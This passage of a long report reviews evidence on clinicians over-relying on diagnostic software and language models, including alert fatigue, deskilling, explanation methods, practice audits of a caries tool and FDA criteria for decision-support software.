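| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of each gap is the help that the radiologists got from correct suggestions. Still, an inexperienced reader who got only one in five right was probably not reading the image very independently.

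In a smaller study, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. They secretly shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category, a change small enough that the errors seemed plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of those cases.

In both experiments, the software was deliberately wrong far more often than a product on sale should be. Radiologists who keep noticing errors probably become warier, so a more reliable product might cause fewer mistakes in total, but each one might be harder to catch.

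Errors of omission seem to be at least as serious. At the University of Nottingham, Yan Chen's team tested 10 British breast screening readers with a commercial program, Lunit, on 60 cases that included 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked. The readers found a median of 71% of those 14 cancers when working alone and 39% when the program was on and showed nothing useful (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026, *Automation bias in action*).

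Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the program had wrongly marked when they used it, compared with 21% when they worked without it. Low scores may have reassured them, because the program displayed any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the marks on a normal mammogram scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on that image when working alone, and two did with the program.

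Both changes are consistent with readers calling back fewer women, which would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy cases. The readers always worked without the program first and with it six weeks later, so something other than the program could have made them less inclined to call women back the second time. They may also have searched less, but the difference in their eye movements was slight (0.44 fixations a second on the missed cancers, compared with 0.47).

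Chen's team suggests that companies should focus on avoiding missed cancers because readers can dismiss false marks. That may hold for mammography, where a false mark usually leads to more tests, but the approach suits bitewing X-rays poorly because a dentist who accepts a false mark may drill the tooth.

The effects look smaller across medicine as a whole. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians gave up a correct judgement for wrong computer advice at rates of 6% to 11%. In the paper's own experiment, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, the rate was about 7%. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect decision 26% more likely.

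### Trials with language models

A language model's advice comes with a fluent explanation, so a doctor may find it harder to dismiss than a coloured box. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had taken a course in using such models. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could use or ignore the model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

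The physicians whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the advice did no harm in the three cases where it was correct, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, but six are missing from the result, which matters a little in a trial this small.

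In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how physicians respond to a model's answers, including the model's own errors. Their system searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering, then shows its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, read the system's answer and sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

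The physicians adopted right advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one source supported the answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after an error of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
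| Kept their own right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The table shows that checking the sources, at least as these physicians did it, gave poor protection against wrong answers when the sources looked relevant. It doesn't establish that the citations persuaded them, because the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad citations, and a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The numbers for wrong advice are also small.

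Participants in another dermatology experiment were hard to persuade. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that participants in a professional dermatology task kept 85% of their correct answers when given wrong advice, but right advice corrected only 10% of their errors. Misleading advice still lowered their accuracy from 51% to 44%. A hospital that knew only how well these clinicians resisted wrong advice would not know how little they gained from right advice.

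Experiments may also exaggerate how much doctors copy advice in their normal work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They did hardly better than chance, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. However, the doctors could have reworded its suggestions, and a test for systematic differences between groups of notes could miss a few bad decisions.

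### Alerts in electronic records

Drug-ordering software produces far more advice than any of these tools, and clinicians reject much of it. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts in American outpatient care. Reviewers considered 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If the sample is representative, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

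Whether reviewers approved an override depended heavily on the type of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about drugs for patients with poor kidney function, but reviewers approved 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney ones. Many allergy alerts are useless because the record lists a mild stomach upset as an allergy, or because the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble. Clinicians have no such obvious reason to dismiss an alert that a dose is too high for failing kidneys, and they may not have the kidney results in mind.

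Clinicians can develop alert fatigue when few of the alerts they get are important. Suppose a clinician gets 40 alerts in a day and two of them are important. Dismissing every alert unread would be right 95% of the time. Reading them all might take 20 minutes, most of it spent on unimportant alerts.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found some direct evidence of alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the visits with the most reminders probably involved the sickest patients, whose other needs also take up the clinician's time. Both studies come from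 outpatient clinics, and surgeons who prescribe between operations could behave differently.

Alerts can also do harm when clinicians follow them. *Black Box Warning* cites two studies of this. In one, wrong alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. In the other, clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart or blood-thinning drugs. The same clinicians may well dismiss some alerts by reflex and accept others that are wrong.

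### Who follows advice, and when

Experience partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. In Dratsch's test, the very experienced radiologists kept far more correct readings than the beginners did. In Milan, when participants saw altered advice first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong software feedback lowered X-ray reading accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students.

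Experienced clinicians also reject good advice more often, as the ear professors did. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners looking for early cancer in the gullet disregarded correct software advice and got the diagnosis wrong in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the software agreed with it. Some may have distrusted the software so much that its agreement made them doubt their own view, but the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), so chance is another good explanation.

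Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the software, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. In the second finding, confidence may be a result of reliance rather than its cause. A pathologist may feel surer after she sees a number close to her own or decides to accept the software's.

Researchers can measure reliance on a number more finely than a simple yes or no:

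weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight clinicians give to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a surgeon first puts a risk at 20%, sees 10% on a calculator and settles on 15%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and a study of cancer risk in which family doctors gave software a weight of 0.54. In their own study, pathologists gave the software nearly as much weight as their first estimate. In Sacks and colleagues' trial of the surgical calculator, the group averages imply a weight of about 0.5 in two of the four cases.

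A weight of a half is best only when both estimates are equally accurate. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the software's estimate is:

clinician's error² / (clinician's error² + software's error²)

Here "error" means the typical size of the clinician's or the software's mistakes. If the clinician's are twice as large, the software's advice should get a weight of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Weighting the two equally would then make too little use of the software's accuracy.

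If the same faint shadow can mislead both the dentist and the software, their agreement is weaker evidence of decay than it looks. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) discusses an experiment in which radiologists gave the software's predictions too little weight and overlooked the overlap between its information and their own. On average, the predictions didn't improve their performance.

Clinicians rely more on software in hard cases. This is often sensible, because a clinician who is unsure has more to gain from help, but it also means that she relies on the software most when she is least able to notice its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which pathologists followed wrong suggestions on hard cases, and research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.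 Clinicians also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a concern for surgical risk scores, because a surgeon can't check a 12% risk of pneumonia the way a dentist can check a marked tooth, by looking again for a few seconds.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Pathologists relied more on the software when Rosbach and colleagues gave them less time. They didn't abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth. Other experiments that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people in a hurry relied less on automation. Perhaps rushed people do whatever is quickest, which can mean accepting a number already on the screen or ignoring a warning that would take time to investigate.

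The Milan experiment gives little support to the idea that clinicians resist wrong advice better if they commit to an opinion first. The radiologists went along with altered ratings in 65 of 180 cases when they saw the software's rating first, and in 61 of 180 when they made their own first. Chance could easily produce that difference. The two figures also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who saw the software's rating first may have agreed with it by making the same error herself, but when she rated first, the researchers could see her move away from her own correct rating. The experiment was small and may have missed a moderate benefit from committing first.

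### What clinicians say they would do

In *Perceptions and attitudes of dental students and dentists in South Korea*, only 7.3% of dentists and 9.2% of students said they would follow software that disagreed with them. German trainees in general practice expressed similar reluctance about language models in interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. One said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it", but three trainees recalled cases in which a model's answer had nearly swayed them.

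Orthopaedic surgeons at one Boston hospital were more open to persuasion. In a survey described in Mass General's *Orthopedic Surgeons Likely to Trust Risk Stratification Models Driven by AI*, 55% said they would probably change their management if a risk model whose data they trusted disagreed with them. Only 31 of the 90 doctors invited replied, and those enthusiastic about such models were probably more likely to reply.

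Clinicians who actually disagree with software tend to accept its advice more often than the Korean dentists predict. The ear surgeons in Seoul accepted the software's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements. The survey question and the experiment aren't equivalent, since a dentist who imagines a disagreement probably pictures a case in which she is sure of her diagnosis, while many real disagreements involve images she would have found doubtful anyway.

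The dentists in the Berlin caries trial could turn the software's marks on and off. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, found that every dentist used the marks. On average, a dentist turned them on after 47 seconds and kept them on for a total of 21 seconds, about a quarter of the viewing time. The dentists did most of the reading without the marks, but they still chose more invasive treatment when they had the software. A brief look at the marks after an independent reading can therefore be enough to change a decision.

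### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Clinicians who rely on software for months may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, some of which can turn into cancer. Software draws a box around suspected growths on the live video. Doctors measure how well they find growths by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one precancerous growth.

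Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

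The drop of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089), but it may not mean that the doctors had lost skill. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the centres nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. The results with the software support his doubt. Doctors using it found growths in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than the same centres had before they introduced it. Since such software usually helps doctors find more growths, this suggests that something else was lowering detection. A change in the patients could also explain the lower rate, since the study compared different people in different seasons.

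Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the skill but changed a habit, perhaps scanning less actively because they were used to a box appearing on the screen. Patients would fare equally badly either way, but the old habit might return within days of removing the software, while a lost skill might need retraining. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

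Surgeons worry that AI will erode clinical skills, but little research has measured whether it does. Among 360 orthopaedic surgeons surveyed for *Orthopaedic surgeons display a positive outlook towards artificial intelligence*, 64.5% named declining skills in the next generation as a drawback, more than chose any other. *AI and the double competence gap in dental education* raises the related concern that students may hand over diagnosis to software before they have learned to do it themselves. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors could not detect this failure to acquire a skill.

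*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is gone. A dental school could do this cheaply by randomly assigning students to learn with or without coloured overlays, then giving both groups plain bitewings to read a year later. For practising dentists, researchers would need unaided readings from before and after the software was introduced, along with a comparison group of similar dentists who never got it. The Polish study's result is so hard to interpret mainly because it had no such group.

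## Ways to keep the clinician's own judgement in use

One way to make sure a dentist reads an X-ray herself is to hide the software's marks until she has saved her own findings. She can then look at the marks and revise her reading, and the program keeps both versions. Over the years, this record would show whether her unaided reading was getting worse.

The Milan radiologists followed altered ratings about equally often whether they read the images before or after seeing the ratings. The order mattered more in a veterinary experiment. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes how 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's output alongside the image, and eight had to record a diagnosis before seeing it. When the software flagged a finding, those who saw its output at once agreed 71% of the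 time, compared with 65% for those who recorded a diagnosis first.

Reading the image before seeing the software's answer took no longer on average, about three minutes either way. But the radiologists who read first hardly used the software. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept their own in about 95% of disagreements, although the software was more accurate than they were.

For findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also compared accuracy when the software was right and when it was wrong.

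| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the output at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Read first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

Reading first, before seeing the software's output, gave clinicians some protection against wrong advice but reduced the benefit of right advice. If the software is right 94% of the time, as it was across all findings, clinicians would give 94.0% correct answers when they see its output at once and 92.3% when they read first. Reading first would give more correct answers only if the software were wrong more than a third of the time. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the calculation counts a dangerous miss the same as a harmless false alarm.

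An experiment with physicians, reported in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, had the opposite result. The physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses. They did best when the advice came after their initial diagnosis and worst with no advice. Those who got the advice afterwards were also better at telling right advice from wrong and engaged more with the software's reasoning. The results may differ because of what the software showed, since the veterinary radiologists saw only a score and a red triangle. Thinking aloud may also make people take a disagreement seriously.

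*The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 rehabilitation physicians, argues that advice given after a clinician has made a judgement can also feel like a challenge to their authority, especially for senior experts. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* adds that overconfidence may distort people's first judgement and then lead them to give it too much weight against the advice.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, 18 observers read 25 bitewings unaided and then, in a second session, with the AI's marks. Students became more accurate, while general dentists and dental radiologists did not change significantly in accuracy. Every group became more confident. The study didn't compare different orders, so it can't show whether reading unaided first helped.

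Reading the image before seeing the software's marks still seems worth adopting for bitewings, because a false mark can lead to drilling and a second look takes seconds. The dentist should have to recheck each tooth on which she and the software disagree. Otherwise, she may ignore the software, as the veterinary radiologists did. The method works poorly for blood pressure alarms, because the anaesthetist has no time to write down an opinion first.

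### Showing doubt and withholding advice

Software can display a confidence score, but a visual mark may influence clinicians more than the number does. The veterinary program showed a score for every finding and added a red triangle to those at 60% or above. Among radiologists who saw the output immediately, 20% reported findings with scores of 55–59%, and 48% reported findings with scores of 60–65%. The small difference in scores can hardly justify such a large increase in reporting.

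Roughly half the jump probably reflects differences between the images rather than the triangle, because the share also rose from 25% to 40% among the radiologists who read first, and they had given nearly all those answers before any triangle appeared. Dental software could avoid some of the remaining effect by making its colour fade gradually as the score falls.

A displayed score also needs to be calibrated. Denti.AI's was not, so a dentist who took it literally would trust some marks too much.

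The software may also give a high score to an image unlike any in its training data, such as a child's bitewing if it was trained only on images of adults. One way to detect this is to train several networks and compare their scores. The veterinary program averaged the scores of eight networks. If four gave a finding 90% and four gave it 20%, the average of 55% would hide the disagreement. The program could withhold its answer when the scores differ too much.

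Whether it helps to withhold the software's advice on unfamiliar images depends on how well the clinician reads them alone. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the software is right on 76 of 80 familiar images and 14 of 20 unfamiliar ones. If a dentist would read 16 of those 20 correctly on her own, withholding the advice helps her. If she would read only 12 correctly, she might do better with the advice and a warning. The screen must also distinguish "no reading" from "nothing found", because a clinician may take an unmarked image to mean that nothing is wrong.

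General warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified invented tissue samples with biased software, and a warning reduced how much of its bias they adopted. Dentists may pay less attention to a warning they have already dismissed hundreds of times. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the software's ability. Three of these also reported some over-reliance or a similar bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. The review lists confidence signals among the influences on whether trust matches ability.

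### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation is meant to let the clinician check the software's reasoning instead of accepting or rejecting its answer whole. For images, it is usually a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the answer. The most common method, Grad-CAM, uses grids inside the network that each record where a learned pattern appears in the image. It calculates how much the score for a finding such as decay would rise if each pattern were slightly stronger, weights each grid by that amount, and adds the grids together to make the heat map.

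The result shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but not why. A bright patch beside a filling could mean that the network detected decay there, or that it has learned to associate the edges of fillings with decay. The red overlay in a dental program usually marks the software's answer rather than the parts of the image that led to it.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The study ran from April 2022 to January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.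 The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided baseline. It also reports that a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and that explanations did not mitigate the harm.

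The explanations did reveal the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps the clinicians didn't know how to interpret a coloured area, or assumed that it was relevant. The study used written cases and an extreme bias, but an obvious fault ought to be the easiest for an explanation to expose.

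Later research has mostly supported this result for heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Clearly positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
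| Accuracy or other effects on decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The figure for decisions overstates how much explanations help, because some of those studies compared an explained answer with no software at all. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the software's answer and 88.5% with a heat map added. The review counts this as a positive result, but nearly all the gain came from the answer, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. Heat maps also did not improve accuracy among 16 orthopaedists.

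The studies of wrong advice are more discouraging. In one, 10 clinicians accepted 86% of the software errors chosen for the test. An experiment with 92 radiologists found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this experiment but didn't count it because people had designed its explanations by hand. In another study, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

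Some researchers reply that heat maps are the wrong kind of explanation. Software could instead show similar past cases, or evidence for and against a diagnosis, so that the clinician has to compare them. Both positive results on safety came from studies of designs like these, with only 16 and 10 participants. In the study of similar cases, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations comes from an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to see either how an image would have to change for the software to change its answer, or one of two kinds of heat map. The changed images scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts, and liking an explanation doesn't show that it would help someone notice an error.

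In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), retrieved example images did not help clinicians read chest X-rays correctly when the software was wrong. Clinicians were right about 25% of the time in these cases, whether they saw retrieved images, a heat map, only the software's answer or no software output. The X-rays that the software got wrong were apparently hard for people too.

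Dentistry has much less evidence. Thaweesapphithak, Thongchotchat and colleagues found 19 studies for their 2026 systematic review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, and 14 were at high risk of bias. Only one of the 19 tested how explanations affect human understanding. The reviewers conclude that the field has not shown that explanations improve trust or decisions. A practice therefore has little reason to pay extra for a heat map, though it may help a dentist find the area the software flagged.

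Surgical risk models can list the factors that raised a patient's score. The list is useful when it exposes a wrong entry, such as heart failure copied from another patient's notes, but it doesn't show which treatment would lower the risk. Anaemia might raise the score because it signals an advanced tumour, in which case a transfusion would improve the blood count without removing most of the danger.

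### Asking for a reason

Software can prompt the clinician to give a reason for overriding it. A useful reason is specific enough for someone else to check, and "clinical judgement" is too vague for that. The surgeon in the Danish simulation who exclaimed "But she is bleeding!" gave a useful reason, which identified something the model couldn't take into account.

Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts would have been especially useful in the case of the American drug alerts, where reviewers approved most allergy overrides but few overrides for patients with poor kidney function. If clinicians explain most allergy overrides with "patient has taken this drug safely for years", the hospital should correct the allergy list. If they give no coherent reason for the kidney overrides, it should look at the prescriptions.

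Answering a question at every alert takes time and irritates clinicians. At ten seconds each, 40 alerts a day take nearly seven minutes, and a clinician in a hurry will pick the first item on the menu. Hospitals should probably reserve the question for alerts about serious harm.

Prompting dentists for a reason only when they override the software could also push them towards drilling, as managers' questions about untreated lesions can. The software could instead prompt for a reason whenever a dentist plans to drill an enamel lesion, whether or not it marked the tooth.

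### A small team for surgical risk flags

A hospital can also send risk flags to a few trained people instead of every surgeon. Massachusetts General Hospital did this for gastrointestinal surgery from May to August 2025. A model scored every scheduled operation, more than 100 a week. A research assistant then read the records of patients above a threshold that surgeons had helped to set, looking for things the model handled poorly, such as descriptions of frailty in the notes. One surgeon reviewed about 10 patients a week and decided whom to send to a clinic that prepares frail older patients for surgery.

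Two reviewers screened more than 2,200 operations, and most surgeons never had to learn how the model worked. Sending scores to a few reviewers instead of everyone avoids much of the alert fatigue. It also gives the reviewing surgeon enough practice to learn where the model tends to fail.

That experience shows that the work is feasible, but without a comparison group it can't show whether patients did better. The St Louis control tower also filtered alerts through a trained team and did not improve the outcomes its trials measured, though it advised staff during operations, when they had little time to act. A small team can also miss a frail patient whom the model gives a low score, because nobody on the team opens the record. The reviewers should therefore also read a few randomly chosen low-risk records each week, and surgeons should be able to refer any of their own patients to the team.

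### Testing the tool before anyone sees its advice

A practice or hospital can first run the software silently on its own patients, with the output hidden from the treating clinicians. For a caries tool, two dentists could separately read the same unmarked bitewings, settle their disagreements and compare the result with the software's marks.

The test can be fairly small. If the software finds about 70% of lesions, a practice needs roughly 80 lesions to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. If each bitewing shows 15 surfaces and one surface in ten has decay, that means about 55 images. The practice should use more, because surfaces in the same mouth tend to resemble each other. A hospital testing a surgical model may need months to collect enough complications, because it has to wait for them to happen.

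*Precision perioperative AI* lists three conditions for a useful preoperative model: calibration at every level of risk, results that hold up in other hospitals, and a link to care that staff can provide. A silent test can check calibration on local patients. Linking the model to care requires planning, since a flag for frailty does little good if the nearest suitable clinic has a three-month wait.

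The silent results can also help set the threshold. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* used a program whose threshold favoured sensitivity. They felt it tended to "overcall certain things", and some waited for the radiologist's report before acting on an abnormal result, losing the time the program was supposed to save. A dental practice should count how many extra lesions each setting finds and how many extra false marks it makes. The dentists, rather than a manager with a revenue target, should then choose the setting.

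### One month's audit of a caries tool

A silent test can't show how dentists respond to the software's marks, so the practice also has to audit the software in use. In an invented example, a practice examines 2,000 tooth surfaces in one month. Its dentists record their own reading, look at the software's marks and then decide. Two colleagues later read the plain images without knowing what the software marked or the treating dentist decided.

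The colleagues check every surface that either the software or the dentist called decayed. For the 1,810 surfaces that both called sound, they check a random sample of 181 and multiply the result by ten.

| Software and dentist | Surfaces | Decayed, according to reviewers | Sound, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked it, dentist agreed | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Software marked it, dentist dismissed the mark | 40 | 10 | 30 |
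| No mark, dentist diagnosed decay | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| No mark, dentist found nothing | 1,810 | about 30 | about 1,780 |

The dentists accepted 84 of the software's 94 correct marks (89%) but dismissed only 30 of its 66 wrong ones (45%). The larger problem is the 36 wrong marks they accepted, which an audit of only the dismissed marks would not reveal. A manager who relies on such an audit will find 10 missed lesions and may tell the dentists to trust the software more.

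In their first readings, the dentists had already found 60 of the 84 lesions in the top row, so the software's marks added 24. They had also made 14 of the 36 false findings themselves, so the marks added at most 22. The dentists filled five of those 22 surfaces. Those five deserve attention first, and the notes and photographs from the drilling may show whether the reviewers or the treating dentist was right.

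The practice should next look at the scores of the wrong marks. If raising the threshold would remove 35 of the 66 wrong marks and only 8 of the 94 correct ones, the change is probably worth making. The practice should be more cautious about the software's sensitivity, because the estimate of 30 missed lesions rests on only three in the sample. The true number could plausibly be between 6 and 86, so sensitivity could be between 47% and 80%. The practice would need to combine several months of samples to narrow that range.

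This audit might take each reviewer about three hours. A dentist who works alone could exchange images with another practice, which would also make it harder for colleagues to excuse each other's habits.

### Watching for drift

The software, the patients and the clinicians can all change after the first audit. A practice can keep 100 bitewings and run the software on them again after every update to see whether the update has changed what it marks. If the marks stay the same but the share of marked surfaces in new patients rises from 8% to 12%, a new X-ray sensor or a different mix of patients is a more likely cause than the update.

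A hospital that uses a surgical model should compare predicted and observed complications every few months. It shouldn't rely on the AUROC, which barely changed in Florida while wound complications rose by nearly half.

Changes in clinicians are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used software to find blood clots in the lungs. Disagreement with the software fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off, though radiologists still differed widely after five years. Falling disagreement could mean that they had learned from the software or that they had stopped questioning it. Follow-up scans showed that disagreements resolved differently depending on whether the software or the radiologist had reported the clot. Hospitals can also check disagreements against later scans, and dental practices can check them against later bitewings.

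### Telling the patient

Patients should know that software contributed to a diagnosis. A dentist could say, "The software marked this spot, so I'm going to check whether there is a hole," rather than "The computer found a cavity," which makes a flag sound like a diagnosis. She should show the plain X-ray before the coloured one and say whether she had noticed anything there herself. If she decides to wait, she can explain what change on the next X-ray would make her treat the tooth.

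Some clinicians may worry that this honesty will make patients trust them less. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye clinic. Participants rated their trust at 5.00 out of 7 when the software suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features or added analyses. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

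In a second experiment with 570 people, the gap in trust appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the software's output together, but not when the doctor assessed the images first. Assessing the images first may therefore reassure patients, even if its effect on accuracy is uncertain. However, the participants were imagining a visit and were not being offered real dental treatment.

For *How surgeons use risk calculators and non-clinical factors for informed consent*, Panton, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues interviewed 13 surgeons. Twelve said it was hard to gauge a patient's understanding, and nearly half were unsure how much information to give. One said the risks worth mentioning are "complications that are common even if they are minor; serious even if they're rare."

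A calculator gives a long list of percentages and leaves that selection to the surgeon. The surgeon can say that about 12 in 100 similar patients get pneumonia, then explain what the calculator omits about this patient and what is likely to happen without surgery. The American College of Surgeons' *ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* includes a warning to patients that its percentages "are only estimates", which is worth repeating aloud. Asking the patient to describe the choice in his own words would help with the difficulty that 12 of the 13 surgeons reported.

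When treatment is irreversible and not urgent, the clinician should offer a second opinion without waiting for the patient to ask. The second dentist should examine the tooth and the unmarked X-ray before seeing the software's marks or the first dentist's plan. Otherwise, the patient may pay for a second opinion that the same marks have already influenced.

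## What regulators and professional bodies require

A practice can choose to test its software silently, or to hide the software's marks until the dentist has read the X-ray. Regulators deal mostly with the company that makes the software, and their requirements depend on whether the software is a medical device.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

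1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
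4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any one of the criteria remains a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets these criteria. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows companies which products the agency means to regulate.

### How the FDA interprets the criteria

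The ban on images and signals covers X-rays and CT scans. It also covers repeated measurements, which the FDA calls patterns. A blood pressure reading taken at a clinic visit is not a pattern, but the pressure wave that the Hypotension Prediction Index uses is, so the index is a device.

Medical information means the kind of facts clinicians use to care for a patient, as long as well-accepted sources support their relevance. It includes a radiologist's written report and a summary of findings from legally marketed detection software. A program that analyzes a bitewing X-ray is therefore a device, but a separate program that takes the dentist's written finding and lists possible treatments may not be.

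A recommendation can be a ranked or unranked list of options, a reminder, or a warning that two drugs interact, but not a specific diagnosis or a directive to give one treatment. The user must also be a professional, which includes dentists, because software that advises patients directly is a device.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the company state whom the software is for, what information it uses, how it was built and tested, and how well it performed. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the clinician. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program remains a device because the company doesn't disclose which facts from the patient's record it considers, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the advice.

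Software for urgent decisions can't meet this criterion because the clinician has no time to check its advice. The FDA gives automation bias as a reason, and counts both following wrong advice and failing to act when the software gives no prompt as forms of it.

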